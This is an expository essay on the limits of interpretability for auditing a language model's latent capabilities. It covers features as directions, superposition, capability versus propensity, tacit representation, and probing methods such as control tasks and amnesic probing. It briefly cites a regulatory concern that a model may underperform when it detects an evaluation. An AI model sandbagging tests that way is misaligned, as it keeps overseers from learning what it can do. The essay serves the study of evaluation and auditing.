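# What active internal features can and cannot reveal about a language model's latent capabilities

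## Activations, weights, features and capabilities

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Because no programmer writes the rules for those predictions, developers learn what the model can do largely by testing it. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numbers a model computes as it runs and look for patterns, called features, that correspond to things people can name, such as a language, a sentiment or a security flaw in a piece of code.

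The absence of active features related to an ability does not by itself show that a model lacks the ability. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can write software that breaks into computers, and finds no active features related to computer attacks on a set of inputs. If the inputs were all cookery articles, this finding is no evidence that the model lacks the ability, because nothing in them called for it. If the inputs were requests to attack a test system, and the model failed at every one, the evidence is much stronger. But concluding that the model lacks the ability still assumes that the ability would involve a recognisable feature, that the auditor's tools would detect that feature, and that the model failed only because it was unable to succeed.

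### How a language model computes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the standard design for language models, in terms of a running vector that they call the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. After L layers the stream at one position is a plain sum:

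h = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

Here h₀ is the token's original vector and each u is what one layer added. A last step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. The other layers, MLP layers, work on each position separately. In a simplified case, with the prompt "The capital of France is", an attention layer could carry information about France to the position of "is", where later layers could turn it into a high score for "Paris". Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information. An auditor who looks at a single layer may therefore miss information that was present a few layers earlier.

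A model's activations are the numbers in the stream and the intermediate results inside the layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Different prompts produce different activations. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that the layers use to read, compute and write. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt.

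Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this difference to an older distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional states and occurrent states, which are active at a given time. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. On this account, a neural network's weights would encode dispositional states and its activations would encode occurrent ones. An unused ability is like the sleeper's belief, so examining the activations on one prompt is a poor way to find it.

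Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a model exactly and can compute its output for any input, but still do not understand it. The variables that would explain a model's behaviour are generally neither its neurons nor its individual weights. Researchers have to posit these variables and then look for evidence of them, somewhat as physicists did with subatomic particles. So a report that a model has no active feature for some ability depends on both a measurement and a theory of what the activations contain.

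### Features as directions

The prevailing theory holds that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a weighted sum:

h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

The input is x, and h(x) is the d-dimensional activation vector at some layer. Each a is the direction for one feature, and each z(x) measures how strongly that feature is present on this input. A feature is active when its z is not zero. Garg and colleagues assume that only a few features, at most k, are active at once, since any one text expresses a small fraction of possible concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the same assumption. It calls the total number of features the "dictionary size" and the maximum number needed for any one input the "description length".

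In this formula the directions are the same for every input, and only the amounts change. If the auditor finds no active feature for computer attacks, this means only that one z equals zero on the inputs examined. The model may still contain the corresponding direction, with a large z on some prompt nobody has tried. Active features also may not reveal how the model combines concepts. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

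Which properties get a direction is less settled than the formula suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any of them. If any function of the input counts, then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" is as much a feature as "cat" is, which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model may have learned about chemistry that chemists have not yet discovered. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The second problem is the practical one for an auditor, because an ability may depend on features that nobody has named, and a search for a named feature would then miss them.

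### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one, and they all pass their outputs on through the same vector. Models seem to get around this limit through superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

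Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

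In the pentagon example, each of the five corners is a feature with an invented meaning. Each feature is a direction of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The table below gives the readings for a text about cooking and for a French text about cooking, with each active feature at strength 1.

| Feature | Direction | Reading, cooking only | Reading, cooking and French |
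|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Chemistry | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| French | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Code | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Sport | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only cooking is active, its reading is the highest. The readings of 0.31 for chemistry and sport are interference, a false signal caused by overlapping directions. A filter that ignores readings up to 0.31 removes them. This method fails when two features are active. The vectors for cooking and French add up to (0.19, 0.59), the same vector that chemistry alone would produce at a strength of 0.62. The filter therefore passes chemistry, which is absent, and blocks the two features that are present.

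Real models have far more dimensions, so interference is less of a problem. If no two directions overlap by more than 0.01 and ten features are active at a strength of at most 1, the interference in any one reading cannot exceed 0.1. Garg and colleagues show that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, which is why superposition is useful despite the interference. The number of features that can be active together is much more limited, and depends on how they are read. If any method is allowed, the number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of features active at once. If the features must be read with a dot product, as the simplest tools do, it grows roughly with the square of k, so doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions. An activation can therefore contain a feature, in the exact sense of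 the formula, even when a dot product fails to recover it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued that the name covers two claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines the weak form as the claim that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong form as the claim that all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The difference matters to auditors because several researchers have proposed to establish safety by listing all of a model's features and checking each one, which requires something close to the strong form. If part of the computation uses anything other than linear directions, including knowledge stored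 in the weights with no direction of its own, a complete list of features can still leave out an ability.

There is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle, and several models arrange numbers along a spiral when they add. How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on how broadly it is interpreted. Elhage, Hume and colleagues remarked that even non-linear representations can be redescribed as linear ones with more exotic features. If the hypothesis can be reinterpreted to fit every counterexample, it gives an auditor no assurance. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of data.

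Their survey includes an example of how much depends on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, to tell whether a square held a white or a black stone. These probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. Linear probes trained to tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the activations did encode the board linearly, but by player rather than by color.

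### Capability, propensity and performance

Even a perfect list of features would not settle what it means for a model to have a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried", with quotation marks to avoid implying that the system has intentions. Capability differs from performance, which is what the system achieves on a particular occasion, so a poor performance does not show that the capability is absent. It also differs from propensity, which is the system's tendency to behave in one way rather than another.

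Capability, propensity and performance can each occur without the other two, as parallel parking shows. Anna can park in almost any gap, but she dislikes doing it and always drives on to the car park. She has the capability, but someone who watched her for a month would see neither propensity nor performance. Ben tries every tight space he passes and has to give up each time, so he has only the propensity. Carla is on her first lesson and would rather not try, but her instructor insists, and she gets the car in because she happens to turn the wheel at the right moment. That is a performance, but one lucky success is weak evidence that she can park.

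A capability is latent when the weights support it but ordinary prompting does not bring it out. To an outside observer, a model that refuses all requests for attack software may look just like one that cannot write any.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. For capability they use a standard curve from the theory of testing:

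P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

The chance of success rises with the model's capability, θ, along a curve whose steepness is set by s, and it is one half when θ equals the task's difficulty, b. Propensity is different because a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. It is therefore modeled by multiplying two of these curves, one rising and one falling, and rescaling the product. The result is hill-shaped, so success is likely only when the propensity lies within a band that depends on the task.

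Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same system chooses correctly. Someone who saw only the first trial might conclude that the system could not compare two numbers. The researchers also ran experiments on six families of language models, with four propensities that included risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone.

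European regulation also distinguishes a model's capabilities from its tendencies. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act, lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive and the tendency to do so under separate headings. The code requires evaluators to try to elicit the model's best performance through prompting, extra computing time, tools and further training, and to guard against the possibility that the model underperforms because it has detected the test. It also says that evaluators should have access to the model's activations where appropriate.

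## What a system represents now and what it could come to represent

A model with a latent capability must have different weights from a model without it, even when both are writing about cooking and have the same active features. The capability could take several forms in the weights. One model might store an answer, another might store facts from which the answer follows, and a third might have only a method for working it out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished these cases in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982).

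### Explicit, implicit, potentially explicit and tacit

*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) sets out three of Dennett's terms. A system represents information explicitly when it physically stores something with that meaning and can interpret and use it. It represents information implicitly when the information follows logically from what it represents explicitly. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never combined the two sentences. A system represents something tacitly when the know-how is part of how it works and no stored statement expresses it. Dennett's remaining term, potentially explicit, covers information that a system can make explicit with the time, memory and procedures it actually has.

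Two small programs show how the terms differ. The first, the table program, stores the product of each pair of whole numbers from 1 to 10 in one order only, so its 55 entries include 7 × 8 but not 8 × 7. It also stores the sentence "the order of the numbers makes no difference", which it can display if a user asks about order, but it has no routine for applying the sentence to an entry. The second, the adding program, stores no products. To multiply 7 by 8, it starts from zero and adds 8 seven times.

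In the table program, 7 × 8 = 56 is explicit, while 8 × 7 = 56 is implicit because it follows from the table entry and the sentence about order. It is not potentially explicit, because the program never combines the entry with the sentence, and a user who types 8 × 7 gets an error message. In the adding program, neither equation is explicit until someone asks for it, but both are potentially explicit. While the program works, the running totals 8, 16, 24 and so on are each explicit for a moment, so someone who looked inside when the total was 24 would not find 56.

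The adding program's ability to multiply is tacit. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which has, in words Spitzer quotes, "the dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions". Engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules of arithmetic, but the calculator never consults those rules. The table program also has some tacit know-how, since it can look up an entry even though no entry describes how.

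### Why implicit and potentially explicit come apart

In everyday speech, "implicit" often describes anything a system could work out. Under Dennett's stricter definitions, information can be implicit without being potentially explicit, or the reverse.

A few axioms of arithmetic imply the product of every pair of whole numbers, including numbers too long for any machine to write down. A program that stored the axioms would represent all these products implicitly but could make only some of them explicit. The way a program searches can also prevent it from making a result explicit. Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist largely of logical statements, looks for a proof by following one line of argument to its end before trying another. If that line never ends, Prolog never tries the others, even if one of them is a two-step proof.

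Conversely, the adding program can make 7 × 8 = 56 explicit, but it stores no premises from which the equation follows. Its instructions are not such premises, even though a mathematician who read them could deduce what the program will output. The program itself adds without deducing anything, since it contains no statements about addition to reason from.

What counts as potentially explicit also depends on how long one is prepared to wait. At a billion additions a second, the adding program multiplies 7 by 8 almost instantly, but it would need more than 300 years to multiply two 20-digit numbers. The method children learn at school needs 400 single-digit products and some additions for the same task. Both methods can in principle multiply any two numbers, so saying that a system "could" produce a result is of little use to an auditor without a limit on the work involved.

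### Information in the flow of control

A system can also have information because of the order in which it does things. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines a program that finds faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because otherwise it would not have got that far. Its memory need not contain any record of this, so an engineer may have to know the program's structure, and not just look at its memory, to infer it.

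Language models do not work through a list of instructions, but they could contain something similar. Suppose a later layer becomes active only when an earlier layer has ruled out a possibility. Activity in the later layer would then indicate that the possibility is false, without the model needing a separate feature to represent this.

Cummins developed the idea from an anecdote of Dennett's, in which a designer of chess programs said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program had that meaning. In one of several explanations Cummins offers, the program considers moves by its weaker pieces first and considers queen moves only when no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, and other pieces can rarely attack in the opening, the queen will come out early even though nobody intended it.

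Opponents could also cause the program's habit of moving its queen. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good players exploit until moving the queen is the only way to protect the knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that consist only of left turns, right turns and houses to count. Nobody could work out the address without following them, on the ground or on a detailed map. In the same way, an auditor who studied only the chess program might never discover the habit, because it depends on how other people play. A language model that browses websites or runs code could have similar habits.

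Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early. It carries out the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Unlike a belief, the instruction can't serve as a premise in reasoning, and evidence can't count for or against it. The computer may hold a copy of the program on a disk, but that copy is data for the software that runs the chess program, not for the chess program itself.

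### Stored beliefs and beliefs ready to form

The philosopher Robert Audi drew a related distinction about human belief in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). He distinguished a belief that a person already has but is not thinking about from a readiness to form a new one. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, and a question brings it to mind. Few people have considered whether Paris is closer to Lyon than to the Moon. Anyone asked will say yes at once, but on Audi's view they had only a disposition to believe it until then. People answer both questions equally quickly, so speed alone does not show whether a person remembered the answer or worked it out.

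Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. He does not draw Audi's distinction, and he acknowledges that a system that believes a proposition p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every possible q. If it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it would also believe that Paris is the capital of France or fish can sing. This is a problem for the "thought log" he wants researchers to build, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes, because no list can have infinitely many entries. He suggests limiting the log to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion.

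These limits would make the log manageable but leave a more basic problem. Chalmers's definition leaves out the work a system must do to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. Two networks could both answer that "p or q" is true but reach that answer differently. Network A stores p and, when asked about "p or q", retrieves p and applies a general mechanism for "or". Network B stores a separate association for that exact sentence. A full log would have the same entry for both, but damage to the "or" mechanism would stop Network A from answering and would not affect Network B. The log would therefore omit information an auditor needs to predict what the networks will do.

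Audi's distinction fits this example well. Network A has a dispositional belief in p and only a disposition to believe "p or q", while Network B has a dispositional belief in both. The distinction is difficult to apply to a real model because a transformer has no separate memory whose entries an auditor could check, and the same weights may help both to retrieve a fact and to draw a conclusion from it.

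The division between activations and weights does not quite match the division between occurrent and dispositional states. If a user mentions at the start of a long conversation that Greg lives in Italy, the model's weights stay the same. The information remains in the activations at those early tokens, where attention layers can retrieve it thousands of words later. Until they do, it resembles a stored belief more than a current thought.

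Where researchers can describe a model's mechanisms, that description is better than one in terms of dispositional attitudes, and it would show the difference between Network A and Network B directly. But nobody has such a description for most abilities of a large model, and an auditor still has to judge what the model could do with a given amount of effort.

### Grading by cost

Accounts of what a system could come to represent tend to rely on the word "readily". The scale below makes that word more precise by grading how much a system needs to form a representation. It is a working scale introduced here, not an established classification. A single pass is one run through all the layers, which is what a language model needs to produce one token.

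| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active now | Nothing further | A feature for French while the model reads a French recipe |
| One pass | A suitable prompt | The capital of France, when a question calls for it |
| Written reasoning | Many passes, with the model's own working as extra input | The product of two long numbers, worked out step by step |
| Examples in the prompt | Demonstrations from a user | The rule of an invented code, after ten pairs of plain and coded words |
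| Slight fine-tuning | A small change to the weights | A skill that the model withholds under every prompt tried so far |

Some philosophers define explicitness by how easily a system can access information. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes this view to David Kirsh, Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin. For Kirsh, explicitness depends mainly on how quickly a system can retrieve information and use it. For Clark, it also depends on the variety of ways the system can use that information. On this view, knowledge stored in a network's connections can count as explicit even when the network is not using it.

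Steiner objects that information can be accessible without being accessed. A person who could recall a phone number in half a second is not thinking of it until they do. The view also gives the wrong result for specialised parts of a system. Much of the information that the human visual system processes never becomes available to the rest of the mind, yet it is present and has effects. So "active now" depends on whether a feature is present on the current input, and only the other grades depend on how hard the information is to access. A feature can be active even if the model could not report it or use it for anything else.

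By Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents some content at a given time if a distinct physical structure occurs whose function is to carry that content. The structures for different contents may share neurons but can't be identical. Features in superposition can therefore be explicit if their patterns differ. Connection weights often don't meet the definition because the same weights help store many things at once, but Steiner accepts that information stored this way can still affect what a system does.

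Limiting the computation a system may use to produce a belief also partly solves the problem of endless attitudes. A fixed amount of computation can handle only sentences up to a certain length, so the number of "p or q" sentences the system could produce becomes finite, though still far too large to list. More importantly, the claim is now that the system could produce any one of these beliefs with a stated amount of computation, not that it has all of them at once.

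The grades are only roughly ordered. Ten examples may teach a model a code that it could not have guessed through any amount of reasoning, and a user can combine examples with written reasoning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that succeeds afterwards is strictly a different model. The result is still informative if the change was small. A few dozen training examples could hardly teach a model to program from nothing, so if it programs well after so few, most of the ability was probably there already. After a million examples, the training may have supplied the ability. Any claim about the last grade therefore needs to include the amount of training.

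### A chess move without a stated reason

Smith, whose essay separated the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis, used chess to argue that a system can make a good decision for a reason that it does not represent anywhere. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through continuations. As a much simplified example, suppose the search looks at four positions that could follow move A and four that could follow move B. The network scores the positions after A at 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and those after B at 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the program plays A.

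Each score is explicit when the network produces it. Once all eight scores are in memory, the fact that A has the higher average is implicit, and it becomes explicit when the program calculates the averages. But a chess player would want a reason, perhaps that B wins quickly if the opponent makes a mistake but otherwise leaves the king exposed. The program has nothing with that meaning and no procedure that would produce it, so the reason is neither explicit nor potentially explicit. Smith suggests that in a real search, with far more positions, only the system as a whole may represent why it rated A above B.

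Smith also borrowed a more general argument from Dennett. To move a knight, a system might look up a rule about knights, but then something has to apply that rule. If applying each rule required another rule, the system would never move, so at some point it has to act without consulting a rule. This is hard to dispute. Steiner notes that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, leading defenders of the idea that thinking consists of operations on explicit symbols, accepted that some rules must be built into the machinery.

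The regress argument shows that every system has some tacit know-how, but not how much. This know-how could be trivial, like the table program's ability to find an entry, or it could include most of what makes a system dangerous. The chess example shows only that the amount can be large. Smith did not expect to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he accepted that some of AlphaZero's knowledge about the strength of positions can be read from its network. He also accepted that at some point a variable must represent the choice of A over B. An auditor might therefore detect a decision without finding the reason for it. That would be a useful warning, but the plan to make models safe by listing all their features requires the list to include the reasons too.

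A language model that compares chess moves in writing is easier to examine because its intermediate results appear in the text, and it has to represent each one, at least briefly, to write it down. The written comparison may still leave out part of what determined the choice.

### Tacit knowledge in a language model

If "tacit" covers anything that a mechanism enables a system to do, the word explains very little. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter test in 1990, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to language models. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule:

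- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Causal systematicity: where several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism is responsible for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong to the pattern share some property inside the system, and this property brings the mechanism into play.

The multiplication programs show why causal systematicity matters. Suppose a programmer adds the 45 missing entries to the table program, so that it gives the same answers as the adding program up to 10 × 10. Interventions can still distinguish the two. Changing the table's entry for 7 × 8 to 57 makes one answer wrong, whereas making the adding program stop one addition too soon makes every answer wrong, because one mechanism produces them all. That common mechanism is why only the adding program passes Davies's test for multiplication.

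Davies thought that standard neural networks would fail the test for syntactic structure. They represent a word by a pattern of activity that varies with its context, so "coffee" has slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and no single property is common to every input about coffee. Budding replies that the test doesn't require an identical property. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and this may be enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism. The reply could be even stronger for a repeated word, because a transformer typically starts with the same vector for a token wherever it occurs, and context changes that vector only in later layers.

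Experiments can test whether the same mechanism handles related inputs. Budding's main evidence that it does is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations until the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time and found that MLP layers in the middle of the network were important for bringing the answer back. Next they edited the weights in those layers so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The edited model also gave answers consistent with Rome when they reworded the prompt. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would have changed its answer only to the original prompt.

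Chalmers points out that the edit did not work in reverse. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "Eiffel Tower". He also notes that the method seems to pick out words more than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Meng and colleagues therefore seem to have found a mechanism that leads from the tower's name to a city, rather than a general belief about where the tower stands. Davies's test always concerns a particular pattern of inputs and outputs, so a model can pass it for questions about the tower but fail it for the wider set that includes questions about the city. An auditor who disabled the route from tower to city, and tested the model only with questions about the tower, might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information altogether.

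Budding also distinguishes two senses in which knowledge can be tacit. It may be tacit because people need special tools to read it from the network, though the right tools would reveal a rule they can state. Or it may be tacit because no meaningful description fits the mechanism, even in principle. Better interpretability methods would solve an auditor's problem only in the first case, and failing to find a rule does not show which case applies.

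### Ramsey's objection

The philosopher William Ramsey argues in *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007) that cognitive scientists should drop the notion of tacit representation, which he says rests on a close link between what a cognitive system is disposed to do and the information it supposedly represents. *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the same book, gives a more general reason. Many researchers are willing to say that any mechanism responsible for a system's performance represents the know-how behind it. By that standard, to use Cummins's example, a rubber band represents how to stretch. A purely mechanical account of the mind, without representations, also becomes almost inconceivable. Ramsey objects that evidence is supposed to be able to refute the claim that minds work by representation.

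Spitzer defends tacit representation by relying on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Spitzer argues that a calculator's circuits qualify, because they contain information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them to. This is not entirely convincing, because the engineers may have given the circuits only the function of doing arithmetic, and not the function of carrying information about how to do it.

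Ward (2026) restates Ramsey's challenge for "directive" states, which guide what a system does rather than describe the world, as motor commands do. Ward argues that treating these states as representations is worthwhile because it helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when circumstances vary. This defence is narrower than Spitzer's and would not obviously justify counting the rubber band as a case of representation.

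An auditor can leave open whether a model's tacit know-how counts as a representation. If Ramsey is right that it does not, a complete catalogue of the model's representations would omit it. If Spitzer is right that it does, the activations still need not contain a separate item that expresses it. Either way, the auditor has to look for it in the model's behaviour across many inputs and in how that behaviour changes when someone alters the mechanism.

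## Telling information a model carries from information it uses

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. If an auditor finds a feature for computer attacks, the model may be using it to plan an attack, or the feature may only reflect the topic of the prompt. Researchers use probes to test whether information is present in the activations. They test whether the model uses that information by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

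### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts whose relevant property they already know, such as sentences in which people have marked every noun and verb. For each word they save the activation vector, h, from one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A and the vector b give each possible label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

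High probe accuracy shows that the property is predictable from the activations. But some of that accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned. If the activations identify each word, a powerful enough probe can learn which words are usually nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always get label 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then define

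selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

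*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label in every sentence, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. High selectivity therefore rules out memorisation but not other shortcuts. Researchers can design controls for those too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will restore its success when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat the control.

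### Usable information

Another response is to measure information relative to the probe. The standard measure, mutual information, is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure an encrypted message tells an enemy as much as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a family of predictors, V:

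H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f\[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f\[x](y) is the probability the predictor gives to the correct answer y after seeing x, and ∅ means it sees nothing. The result, called V-information or usable information, is in bits. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation, such as when someone decrypts a message.

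In a small example, a model's hidden state copies two random bits, a and b, and the model always outputs a. The last column gives the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when they differ.

| a | b | Output | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe reads b from the model's state with 100% accuracy. But setting b to 0 on every input never changes the output, so the model does not use b even though its state carries it.

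The exclusive-or is harder to read. A predictor that sees nothing gives each answer a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Logistic regression, the linear probe for a choice between two labels, gives each bit a weight and adds them up. A positive weight on a helps when b is 0 and hurts when b is 1, and the same is true of b, so the best it can do is to give both bits a weight of zero. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A two-layer probe can compute

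(a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. It can bring its uncertainty as close to zero as one likes, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The second probe computes the exclusive-or itself, since this model never combines the two bits. The probe's success does show that a small network, such as an MLP layer in a transformer, could compute the exclusive-or from the hidden state. But it doesn't show whether the model's later layers have the right weights to do so. An auditor should therefore trust simple probes more for finding what a model has already worked out, and use powerful probes more for estimating what some later computation could extract.

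### Information that models carry without using

Real networks also contain information like b. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. Some networks trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. Others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.79% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training. Guessing would have given 50%.

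Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases, still above chance. In a simpler experiment, they trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance, even though the task didn't depend on it. Networks with fewer dimensions carried less of this irrelevant information. So a probe that recognises requests for attack software might succeed on a model that cannot write any, because recognising the topic is much easier than carrying out the request.

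In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT's final layer could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

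| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe easily found where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt performance. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than deleting random directions did, and performance mostly recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech and retrained the output layer. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because deleting that information removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 destroys nearly everything.

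The finding about phrases comes from deleting the information at the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might have used it earlier. Their method also leaves in place any information that only a nonlinear probe could read. In the two-bit example, the method would find no directions to delete for the exclusive-or, even if the model's output depended on the exclusive-or.

### The Othello board

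In the network trained on records of Othello games, the information is both present and used. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. They never gave it a board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

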